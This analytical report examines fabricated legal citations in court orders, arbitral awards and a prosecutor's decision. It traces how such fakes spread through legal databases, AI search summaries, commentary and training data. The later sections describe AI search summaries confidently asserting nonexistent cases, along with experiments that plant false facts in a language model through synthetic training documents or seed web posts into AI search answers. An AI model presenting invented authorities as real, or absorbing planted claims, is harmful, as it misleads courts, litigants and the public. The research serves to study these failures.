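The appeals court in *Shahid* made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases in the order, because it may not decide disputed facts, and it could only speculate that AI had written the brief. It did note that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, which it thought consistent with a general-purpose language model, since early work by Stanford researchers had found that such models misstated a court's core ruling at least 75% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because the 75% came from direct questions about holdings, and the models that drafted whole documents for Liu and colleagues got far fewer citations wrong. The pattern of errors makes AI use a reasonable suspicion,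 but nobody proved it.

The false authority in California's example came from the web. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that had stayed with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. A paralegal friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale. It described *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926 as a "watershed" ruling that custody decisions must consider the parties' emotional well-being. The case does not exist, and the citation belongs to a criminal appeal, *People v. Mozingo*. Munoz showed the article to her cousin Bonar, who was representing her for free.

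Bonar cited *Twigg* in a letter to Torres's lawyer, along with a 1995 *Marriage of Teegarden*. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986, has a different citation and concerns financial support for a disabled husband. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. Torres filed a reply that disputed her facts but did not challenge *Twigg*.

A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the dispute in September 2024, ruled against Torres, and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. She included *Twigg* and *Teegarden*, the fake cases her opponent had cited, and the court approved her text as matching its oral ruling. Nobody recorded the hearing, so it is unclear whether the commissioner had relied on the two cases in the oral ruling or the lawyer had taken them from the other side's papers.

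When Torres later told the Court of Appeal that the cases were fabricated, Bonar called the accusation baseless. She supplied two more reporter citations and a decision date for *Twigg*, all false and none from the Reddit article. She admitted that the opinion did not exist only when the court demanded a copy. She said she had assumed that the trial court had already vetted citations in its official record.

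Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another California appeals court, named this process in *Citation Laundering*. He argues that a fabricated authority gains credibility each time it passes into a more official document, because the next reader sees the document and not the source. Bonar's excuse fits his account well, since she had helped put *Twigg* before the trial court and then treated its appearance in the court's order as a reason to believe it was real.

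It is less clear that AI invented *Twigg*. The law firm AALRR describes the order as resting partly on case law that a computer program fabricated, but the court wrote only that AI had "apparently generated" the false *Teegarden*. Bonar conceded that AI tools may have supplied the extra details about *Twigg*. Nobody traced where the blogger got the case, so a person could have made it up.

The Court of Appeal published its decision in March 2026 to warn judges as well as lawyers. In a footnote, it recommended that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, consider guidance on verifying citations, particularly in orders that parties draft. Eight days later it expanded the footnote. Under a state standard, judges who use generative AI were already supposed to verify the output, including material that others prepare on their behalf. Mixon, in an article published the same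 day, took this to cover a lawyer's proposed order. The court thought that, on its face, the standard applied only when judges or their own staff use AI. That reading fits the wording better, since the duty falls on a judicial officer "using generative AI," and the commissioner in Kyra's case may never have used it. The footnote therefore adds that judges and staff who do not use AI have just as much need to check the citations in proposed orders.

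In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia faced the same problem in a criminal case. Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. Leslie opposed her request on behalf of the prosecution and prepared most of the order denying it, which the trial court issued in September 2025. Nine of the order's citations referred to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, and further checking raised the number to at least eleven.

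The justices discovered this themselves. At oral argument they asked Leslie whether the citations had been in the version she gave the trial court. "No, your honor, I do not believe so," she said, and added that someone had revised the order. A week after the court ordered a written explanation, she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft both the briefs and the proposed order. Her admission makes *Payne* a proven case of AI error, which *Shahid* is not. She also identified 12 more false authorities in her trial court filings and withdrew nine from her appeal brief.

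The court cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It also urged trial judges to review proposed orders knowing that AI may have helped write them. A ban on party-drafted orders would go further, but it would take away the help that led busy judges to rely on them. Requiring the drafter to attach a copy of every cited case would be less burdensome and would at least expose cases that do not exist.

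### Errors that start with the decision-maker

Judges' own staff have also introduced errors. Neals, the New Jersey judge who withdrew an opinion in July 2025, explained what happened in a letter that October, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case, against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Until then, he had told staff about his policy only verbally. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but the court mistakenly posted this one before any review. Defence lawyers raised the errors about three weeks later.

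Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of his July 2025 order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant," and that the court had issued an early draft without its usual review. He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. His chambers now have a second clerk review every draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases from Westlaw.

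The judges' admissions confirm that AI was used, but not every error in the orders involved case law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders between them misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Both judges blamed human oversight, and neither explained how an unchecked draft went out under his name.

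Both judges also took the faulty version off the public docket so that nobody would cite it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reported that Grassley wanted them to restore the originals to preserve a transparent history. Both aims are reasonable, and keeping a copy with a prominent warning on every page would serve them better than removal. Wingate acknowledged that his original order survives in the court file anyway, as an exhibit to a later motion.

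The Indian case went through two tribunals before anyone intervened. In August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal cited six precedents. A suspended director appealed, and in September 2025 the appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal and listed all six precedents in its own judgment.

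At the Supreme Court, the director's lawyer argued that the precedents were fake. The judges looked up each one. Three did not exist, and a fourth had a citation that belonged to another case. The other two were real cases with correct citations, but they did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. An existence check would have caught four of the six at either tribunal.

The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the cases came from the tribunal's own research. The parties did not dispute that the precedents were false. The Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated, but the court's July 2026 judgment names no tool and records no admission from the tribunal, so the authorities are proven false, but the use of AI is only inferred. The same is true of an Andhra Pradesh trial court order that rested on four fabricated judgments, according to Law and Other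 Things' *Phantom Precedents*. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026) called those judgments "allegedly AI-generated."

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties choose, and their awards are harder to challenge than court rulings. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court considered a care home's claim for about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late because the contract allowed 90 days for written notice of a dispute, and the notice went out nearly three years after the health body's final refusal.

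The arbitrator's analysis cited six authorities. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that five did not exist: three court rulings, an earlier arbitral award and an academic article. The sixth, a labour tribunal decision, was real but did not support his point. The court inferred from these citations that he had handed the reasoning to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) presents the AI use as fact and calls the ruling the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) describes the cases as "likely" AI-generated, which better matches an inference from the citations.

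The court annulled the award because the process was unfair. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own reasoning, and none of the authorities in this analysis was both real and relevant. Quebec law does not let a court annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the court thought the 90-day clause was valid anyway. An arbitrator may still use researchers, translators or software, as long as the arbitrator makes the decision.

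### What an appeal corrects

Courts differ over when a false authority invalidates a decision. India's Supreme Court was the strictest, declaring that a decision relying on fake precedent is no decision at all, even if the material had only an indirect bearing on the result. The Quebec court would let an award stand if the fault could not reasonably have affected the outcome. In *Shahid*, the Georgia appeals court cancelled the order because it could not meaningfully review a ruling that rested on nonexistent cases. When there is no transcript of the hearing, appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, but Shahid overcame that presumption by showing that both cases were fictitious.

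The Indian rule is easy to apply and leaves judges no room to excuse a colleague, but one fake citation could undo a decision that real cases amply support. A test of effect avoids this, but it requires a court to guess what a decision-maker would have done without the false authority. Under either approach, the usual remedy is to decide the matter again. The Indian bank's application went back to the first tribunal 22 months after that tribunal had approved it, and the Supreme Court expressed no view on who should win. Payne's appeal also had to wait for a new order.

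California's Court of Appeal held that a court abuses its discretion when it relies "in material part" on fictional cases, and that the commissioner had done so. But it refused to reverse the order because Torres had forfeited the objection. A party who fails to raise an available objection in the trial court usually can't raise it on appeal. Torres's lawyer had never objected to *Twigg* and had drafted the order that cited it. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture, but it thought that would excuse the lawyer's failure to check.

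The rule is sensible because an early objection lets the trial judge fix a mistake easily, and because without the rule a lawyer could notice a fake case, keep quiet and raise it on appeal if the client lost. It fits Torres's situation better than that of a self-represented litigant who trusts a citation in a lawyer's brief. But a false authority in an order can also mislead people outside the case, who had no chance to object. The Court of Appeal at least warned them about *Twigg* by publishing its opinion.

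Other errors never get that far, because someone has to notice the false authority and the losing side has to be willing to pay for an appeal. Even then the appeals court may repeat the mistake, as India's appellate tribunal did. Nobody knows how many orders contain undetected false authorities, because every count is based on the ones somebody caught. An order can also survive after a court has exposed its authorities as false, as when Munoz kept Kyra under an order that cites only *Twigg* and *Teegarden*.

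## How false authorities spread through legal databases, search answers and commentary

When a court publishes an opinion containing a false authority, the error spreads as legal databases load the opinion, search engines index the copies, and librarians and bloggers write about it. Other fabricated authorities begin on a website or in a search answer and reach lawyers from there. The evidence of spread is good for the two big American databases and patchy for search answers. Only a few cases are known in commentary, where much of the concern is based on how easily such errors could spread.

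### Legal databases

When Judge Castel sanctioned Mata's lawyers on June 22, 2023, his opinion discussed the invented cases by name and attached a copy of *Varghese*, with a watermark telling readers not to cite or quote it as authority. Westlaw and Lexis both took in the full text of the fake decision at first, according to UNC Law Library, which three years later published the recollections of a law librarian who had checked both services that night. The services also turned the citations inside it into links, which led to other fake cases.

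Probably nobody at either company chose this. A program that scans opinions for text formatted as a volume, reporter and page will match fake citations as readily as real ones, and a watermark doesn't stop it. The librarian emailed contacts at the databases the next morning. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the fake decision and added disclaimers. Subscribers can read the picture, but it contains no links.

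By 2026, legal databases routinely flagged opinions that contained suspect citations. Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of an affected opinion, usually within a day or two of adding it to the database. It warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel," adds that they are not attributable to the court, and tells readers that links are unavailable. In June 2026, Lexis was replacing its older warning with a box that refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid," next to a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Lexis also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind of error it was.

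Westlaw's wording suits *Mata* better than some later cases. In *Shahid*, the Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two fake cases, so a note on that order blaming only a party would be wrong. A bigger limitation is that editors can flag only fakes that somebody has noticed, and an opinion by a judge who missed one looks like any other. Most of the flagged opinions are disciplinary rulings, in which the court has already identified the fakes and a careful reader hardly needs the note.

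Lexis and Westlaw both leave the false citation in the opinion but try not to link it to anything. They have sometimes mistakenly linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. A reader who clicks such a link sees a genuine opinion and may think the cited case exists, unless they also compare the case names. Lexis designed its new system to prevent this by quarantining suspect citations, and the librarian expected Westlaw to do something similar soon.

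Removing links has a drawback when the cited case is real and only the quotation is false, as with a quotation the Seventh Circuit dealt with in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Readers then have to look up the real opinion by hand, which makes it slightly harder to check whether it says what is claimed.

The librarian counted the flagged opinions on June 5, 2026, and also gave the number of American cases that Charlotin had collected by the start of that month:

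| Count | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions with a Lexis warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Opinions with a Westlaw warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| American cases in Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

The three counts nearly agree on federal cases. For state cases, the Lexis figure is 64% of Charlotin's and the Westlaw figure is 45%. This gap doesn't prove that the two services have failed to label opinions they hold, because the lists use different criteria and the services may not carry some of the state trial orders that Charlotin collects. Still, the gap makes state courts the first place to look for unlabelled opinions.

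Even these counts are fragile, because the librarian found the warnings by searching for their wording. The text of the new Lexis box was not yet searchable. Westlaw had changed its wording about a month earlier, and the librarian found out only when a saved alert for the old wording stopped working. Westlaw has since made the search a little easier by adding lawyers' use of AI to its subject index, which listed 54 entries on the topic by June.

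Readers without a subscription, by contrast, can read the Divisional Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* on the National Archives' free site for English judgments. The June 2025 ruling concerns lawyers who had put fake cases before the courts. Paragraph 35 reproduces a passage in which a barrister, Sarah Forey, described what the High Court had supposedly "emphasized" in *El Gendi v Camden*, a case on housing for homeless people. The judges do not state until paragraph 36 that *El Gendi* does not exist.

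Someone who reads the judgment in order will see the correction, but a search tool that extracted only paragraph 35 would get a confident statement of a false holding from an official website. This is only a possibility, but it shows why it matters where a correction is placed. The citation is also misleading, because English courts number their own judgments and the number Forey gave for *El Gendi* belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. A program that built links from the number alone would repeat the fault that Westlaw and Lexis have had.

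Charlotin also prints some fakes by name in his free database, but he puts a label such as "Fabricated" beside them. One entry describes a Canadian trademark dispute involving Monster Energy, in which a party cited *Hennes & Mauritz AB v M & S Meat Shops Inc*. Someone who saw that name elsewhere and searched for it might learn that the case is fake. Some of the database's case summaries are generated by a language model and labeled as such, so they need checking against the rulings too.

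Judges can keep people from copying a fake case out of their opinions by leaving out its name. A federal court in California did so in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), where it fined a lawyer $2,500 for a motion containing a fabricated case. But anyone who later searches for the case will not find a court's statement that it is fake, and may conclude that it is merely unpublished. Naming the case and saying in the same sentence that it does not exist would help later readers more than either Castel's appendix or leaving the name out.

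### Search answers

Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and found nothing, a warning that he explained away. A person who searches for a fake case may now get an answer, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results.

Midwest Frontier AI Consulting's *When Two AIs Trick You* describes a small test of how those summaries handle a fake citation. In July 2025, Iowa's disciplinary board for lawyers moved to strike filings by Royce Turner, a suspended lawyer who wanted his licence back. He had cited "In re Mears, 979 N.W.2d 122 (Iowa 2022)." The board said the case might exist but not support his point, while the consultancy concluded that it was made up.

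The consultancy searched Google for the citation. The AI summary presented *In re Mears* as a real Iowa Supreme Court decision about fees for court-appointed lawyers, with footnotes leading to *Mears v. State Public Defenders Office*, a 2013 case. A later search for the same citation produced a different account, linked to *Garrison v. New Fashion Pork*, a 2022 Iowa decision. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, answered on the first try that *In re Mears* "is a 2022 Iowa Supreme Court decision." It then reported finding no summary or holding, suggested that the case might concern charitable trusts, and recommended a legal database.

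Google's two answers appear to rest on partial matches. One set of sources matched the surname, the other matched the court and the year, and both times the model wrote as though it had found the case. *Varghese* could cause the same confusion because a 2008 New York case has a similar name, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. Signs of trouble were available, but neither Comet's answer nor Google's second summary mentioned them. Comet left out the Turner dispute, which was the one relevant source.

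Three searches for one fake case can show that this failure happens but not how often, and Google and Perplexity have since changed their products. The later tests are larger but cover other subjects. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a study in which the AI company Oumi checked Google's summaries on 4,326 searches. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February, with Gemini 3.

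That is a real improvement, but about 390 answers in the sample were still wrong. It is hard to say how well the figure applies to fake cases, because a search for one rests on a false premise and the correct answer is that no such decision exists. The older models that Dahl and colleagues tested often accepted false premises about real cases, and a general accuracy score doesn't show whether newer search tools still do.

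People outside the courts also rely on AI search answers, and they have less reason to suspect them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews* page, an Idaho hunter reportedly got a ticket in 2025 for hunting a day early after relying on one. Wildlife agencies in several states warned about such errors.

### A prosecutor's invented precedent

In England, a search answer reportedly supplied a false authority for an official decision. Ravinder Dhillon is a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. On April 21, 2026, she decided to continue prosecuting a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

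The boy's lawyers, who were challenging the prosecution in the High Court, did not see this record until the CPS disclosed it on October 7. They then discovered that *R v J* does not exist, and the CPS agreed. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) bases this account on the court's judgment of October 29.

The invented name would have looked quite normal because English courts often conceal children's names. A High Court judge had dealt with the boy's own request for anonymity in July, in *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions* (MacDonald, 2026), so his case also goes by initials. Searching for a name like "R v J" is close to useless because so many genuine cases have similar names. The court's own number for the judgment is the only part of the citation that a reader can usefully look up.

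Dhillon said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles in her record were not in that decision. If they were right, her correction replaced a fabricated authority with a real one that did not contain those principles, and checking that the case existed would not have caught the second error.

The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) gives their reasoning. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, whatever their source, and that several were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the rest. They dismissed the challenge, and the prosecution went on.

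That reasoning is sound in the boy's case, because a correct statement of law doesn't become wrong when someone attaches a fake case to it. But the judges did not say where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case, but the CPS confirmed only that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet." The CPS added that its policy bars staff from using AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. Staff could easily fail to apply such a policy to an AI summary that appears unrequested on a results page, because they may not think of reading it as using AI.

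Earlier in 2026 the CPS had admitted to putting hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, and Rose notes that those errors came to light before the hearing. By contrast, *R v J* remained in an internal record for more than five months, supporting a decision to prosecute a child, because nobody outside the CPS had seen it, and it might have stayed there without the court challenge.

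Forey, the barrister who cited *El Gendi*, also pointed to search summaries, but her account is much weaker evidence. She first told a judge that she had dragged the citation from her own list of cases. He rejected this because a list compiled from law reports could not include a case that doesn't exist. She then denied using AI tools. The evening before her Divisional Court hearing, she filed a second statement saying that she may have searched with Google or Safari and drawn on AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. By then she had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice, so the court could not find out where its contents came from.

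Her story could still be true, and it describes an easy mistake to make. But a search summary leaves no trace in the document a lawyer writes afterwards, and the same search may give a different answer the next day, as the *In re Mears* test showed. Courts often have to leave the question unresolved. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the record "less than clear" about the source of a fake citation and concentrated on the lawyers' failure to read the case.

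Some fabricated citations reach law librarians. Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations* describes an enquiry in which librarians tried every tool they had before concluding that the case did not exist. Librarians are used to correcting citations with errors, such as a misspelt party name or the year and volume in the wrong order. A fake looks like a real citation with an error in it, so a conscientious librarian may spend longer on it than on a real one.

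### Blogs, vendors' pages and official reports

A supposed Pennsylvania court rule is the clearest example of a false authority passing between commentary and search answers. In the spring of 2026, anyone who asked Google about Pennsylvania's rules on lawyers' use of AI could read that the state had required disclosure in all court submissions since August 2024. Pennsylvania has no such rule. Some judges have their own orders, the state Supreme Court has a rule that covers only court staff, and two bar associations issued an opinion in 2024 that they described as advisory.

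Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) reports that Brian Alenduff, who maintains a tracker of legal AI rules, investigated where the claim came from. He believes it first appeared in a blog post by Paxton.ai, a legal technology vendor, which stated that Pennsylvania "mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions" and gave August 2024 as the date. Google listed the post as a source, and Google's AI summary used nearly the same words. A second site, Twinladder.ai, also repeated them.

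Google's model accurately summarised a page that was wrong, and seems to have made nothing up itself. How the error got into Paxton's post is unknown, as is whether Twinladder copied it from Paxton or from Google, but the shared wording makes it unlikely that Twinladder made the same mistake independently. A reader who compared all three would find that they agreed and might take this as confirmation, even though the claim probably came from a single source.

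This error does little damage, since a lawyer who believed it would only disclose more than necessary. But a false rule that gave people an extra month to appeal could cause them to lose their case.

A few web posts can be enough to plant a claim in search answers. The journalist Thomas Germain posted in a few places online that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and ChatGPT and Google's summaries repeated it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a similar, larger test. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, such as a toy and an aroma storage box, and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 210 answers per topic.

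Nine of the ten inventions appeared in the answers, either through a link to the posts or through details that the researchers had planted in them. For the toy, roughly a fifth of the answers cited the posts, and nearly as many contained the planted details. The aroma storage box did not appear, apparently because the services misread its name. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most often, and DeepSeek never cited them.

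The experiment left out sensitive subjects, and law was not among the ten topics. Still, as with an invented toy, no genuine page about an invented case exists to outrank the false one, and this is the similarity that matters most for a search engine. Search services might treat legal questions more cautiously or favour courts' websites, but the experiment cannot show whether they do.

A false authority in commentary can also reach a court without a search engine. The fictitious *Marriage of Twigg* did so after a friend passed on the Reddit article that described it.

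False authorities can also reach official reports. The consulting firm Deloitte misquoted a court ruling in a 2025 report for the Australian government. Anyone who repeated the quotation could have cited a government publication for it, and few people check a judge's words when they find them in one.

Beyond these, documented examples are scarce. Law-firm newsletters, practice notes, law reviews and textbooks all describe what courts have held, and their writers use the same chatbots as everyone else, so it would be surprising if none contained a false authority. But the few known cases are a poor guide to how many exist. A brief has an opponent who gains by exposing its errors and a judge who may write an opinion about them, while a newsletter has neither, and a firm that discovers a mistake can correct the page without telling anyone.

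Errors in printed sources could last a long time even before AI existed. Above the Law reports that an official compilation of federal statutes in 1874 omitted words that Congress had written into a civil rights law, and that courts then worked from the shortened text. The site blames this omission for qualified immunity, the doctrine that protects officials from many lawsuits. Whether or not that is fair, lawyers could have checked the original statute but mostly had no reason to.

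### Why *Varghese* did not spread

By June 2026, hundreds of decisions had cited *Mata*, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the most famous fabricated case. The Fifth Circuit mentioned it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), while disciplining a lawyer, as an example of the danger of fabricated cases. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis links the citation to anything. UNC Law Library calls this a "small mercy" and a sign of success.

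*Varghese* is good evidence that labelling works when everyone knows a case is fake, but it had unusual protection. Avianca's lawyers objected within two weeks, before any court had relied on it, and the databases removed its text within days of the ruling. The case became so notorious that a search for its name now leads straight to an account of the fraud. The citators also count only court decisions in their own collections, so they would miss briefs, prosecutors' files, chatbot answers and any order that a court never published. The barrister Matthew Lee, whose British tracker had 101 entries by November 2026, told the *Guardian* that these might be the "tip of the iceberg" because courts do not publish every order.

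An ordinary fake probably spreads even less than *Varghese* because hardly anyone sees it. It appears in one brief in one lawsuit, and the next person who asks a chatbot for help may well get a different invention. The fakes most likely to spread are those that appear in public places where people look for law and that nobody well known has exposed. *Twigg* was one of these until March 2026, when the California Court of Appeal published its opinion. Before then, anyone who doubted the case had no ruling to confirm that it was fake.

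## How false authorities can return through training data

A search engine can pick up a false authority within days. A language model can learn one from its training data, but that takes longer because a developer has to collect the text, clean it and train a new model on it. The model may then repeat the citation to people who never saw the original document. No step in this process reliably stops a false authority. The number that get through is much less clear, because most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from fields other than law.

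### From a court file to a training corpus

Briefs filed in American federal courts go into PACER, which charges for documents. RECAP, a browser add-on from the non-profit Free Law Project, automatically sends a free archive a copy of each document its users buy. Free Law Project also runs CourtListener, whose opinions anyone can download in bulk. Another large source, the Caselaw Access Project, draws on the printed volumes of the Harvard Law Library.

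Developers can get this material ready-made in open datasets such as *Pile of Law* (2022), *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). Not all of them include briefs:

| Dataset | Published | Court opinions | Dockets and court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pile of Law* (training portion) | July 2022 | 3.4 million | 1.5 million from CourtListener, 48,000 from the Supreme Court |
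| *The KL3M Data Project* | April 2025 | 6.9 million | 16.8 million in one RECAP collection, 1.9 million in another, 642,000 dockets |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | June 2025 | 6.7 million | None listed |

*Pile of Law* came out four months before ChatGPT, so its briefs contain only kinds of error that predate ChatGPT. The KL3M figures describe the collection in April 2025, almost two years after the sanctions in *Mata*. By then, its RECAP documents could have included any brief with fake cases that a RECAP user had bought. A dataset of only opinions excludes briefs, but it can still include an order that relied on a fake case or a sanctions opinion that reprints one.

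Leaving out filings would remove a lot of training text. KL3M's two RECAP collections contain about 71 billion tokens, more than four times as many as its court opinions. They include judges' orders as well as lawyers' briefs, so not all of that text is equally likely to contain false authorities.

Commercial developers rarely list their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which court archives it includes. Many models are also trained on general web crawls. Meta's LLaMA, for example, used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as Niimi (2025) notes in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. A crawl can collect news stories about fake cases, copies of opinions, and posts like the Reddit article that described *Marriage of Twigg*. It can also collect documents that a more careful dataset leaves out. KL3M, for instance, includes British legislation but not British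 judgments, whose licence restricts computational analysis. A less careful developer might still collect the *Ayinde* judgment, including the paragraph that describes the non-existent *El Gendi* case as if it were real.

Developers filter text for quality before training. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists the cleaning steps for CourtListener's data: correcting scanning errors, removing boilerplate and repeated characters, and repairing tags. None of these steps involves looking up citations. KL3M's software scores documents on features such as line length, capital letters, punctuation and word variety. It measures how far each document departs from high-quality legal text, so a polished brief that cites invented cases would probably score well.

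Developers also remove duplicates, usually by comparing digital fingerprints of whole documents or of overlapping runs of words. This can reduce ten copies of one sanctions order to one, but it does little about ten different articles that each mention the same fake case. It may also keep the wrong version of a document. For example, the original of Judge Wingate's faulty order is still in the court file, and software that treats it and the corrected replacement as duplicates could keep either one.

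### How often a model has to see a citation

A model can train on a false citation without learning it. Models tend to guess at facts they have seen only once, and a typical fabricated case appears in one brief and perhaps one court order.

Niimi measured how repetition in training text affects a model's recall of academic references. He used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears in that text. He asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 answers by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

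GPT-4.1's accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75 among the real papers. The trend shifted at around 90 citations and flattened near 1,200, beyond which the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right even at the lowest citation counts, but needed far more repetition to get journal names, volumes and page numbers right.

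An ordinary fake case has far fewer than 90 citations. Even *Varghese* has far fewer in court decisions, although news stories have repeated its name many times. If a model did learn a fake case from a few mentions, it would probably retain the name better than the numbers. It might then attach a new volume and page to the old name, which would make the copy hard to trace. The thresholds may not apply to law, because Niimi tested one model on 100 references, and academic citation counts are only a proxy for appearances in the corpus.

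In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) directly controlled how often they repeated a false fact. They generated thousands of documents supporting each of 24 false facts, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on one false fact at a time, usually with 40,000 supporting documents and as many ordinary web pages. The model typically began to answer in line with the false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

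When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model repeated the false fact just as readily in answer to direct questions. It was much less likely to apply the fact in related tasks, such as writing code or estimating a quantity that depended on it. That difference gives little protection against fake citations, because a model can do harm just by repeating one.

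Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and the source's apparent prestige made no clear difference. Mixon's account of citation laundering depends on readers trusting a court order more than a blog post, but in this experiment a blog post would have taught the model as much as an order. The researchers mention earlier work in which models learned to favour reliable-looking sources, so the question is unsettled.

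False material was also far more concentrated in these experiments than it would be in a real corpus. Half of the training documents supported one false claim, whereas a fabricated case might appear in a handful of documents among billions. The 2,000-document figure therefore doesn't establish a safety threshold, but it does suggest that a model is unlikely to learn a fabricated case from a single brief.

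### Learning from text labelled false

Courts repeat the names of fake cases when condemning them. Castel's opinion repeatedly names *Varghese*, as does nearly every article about *Mata*. Ideally, a model trained on this text would learn that *Varghese* is fake.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings stop a model from learning false claims in its training data. They put a notice at the top of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, they added a longer preamble that identified which details were untrue. Both warnings weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its acceptance of plausible ones. The model could recognise the documents as false when the researchers showed them to it and asked whether they were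 trustworthy, but it had not applied that ability during training.

Across several model families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones. Telling a trained model that it had recently learned something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, made little difference except on the absurd claims.

A fabricated case is normally plausible, because nothing in common knowledge rules out, for example, a 2019 decision about a passenger named Varghese. But the experiment's warnings came before text that asserted the false claim at length, while most sanctions orders deny that a fake case exists in the same sentence that mentions it or the next. A model that learns which words occur together should learn from such an order to associate "Varghese" with "non-existent".

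The experiment more closely resembles the copy of *Varghese* attached to Castel's opinion, which has a watermark over pages of confidently stated false law. It is also close to a Westlaw opinion with an editor's note at the top and the fake citations many pages below. Long documents carry a further risk because training software often splits them into pieces. If a split falls between the warning and the fake case, the model trains on the fake case without the warning. About one in 20 of KL3M's opinions runs to 8,000 tokens or more.

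One kind of label did work, an instruction at the start of a conversation to pretend that a set of false facts was true. After the researchers trained the model on such conversations, it no longer gave answers based on those facts once the instruction was removed. The same instruction was only partly effective at the top of ordinary documents. Since court opinions are ordinary documents, a developer would have to rewrite them as staged conversations to get the full benefit, and deleting the fake citation would be easier.

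### One apparently inherited citation

The most direct evidence comes from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which studied 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found these citations by scanning 4,841 papers and having people check the suspicious references. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers that contained the fabricated citations.

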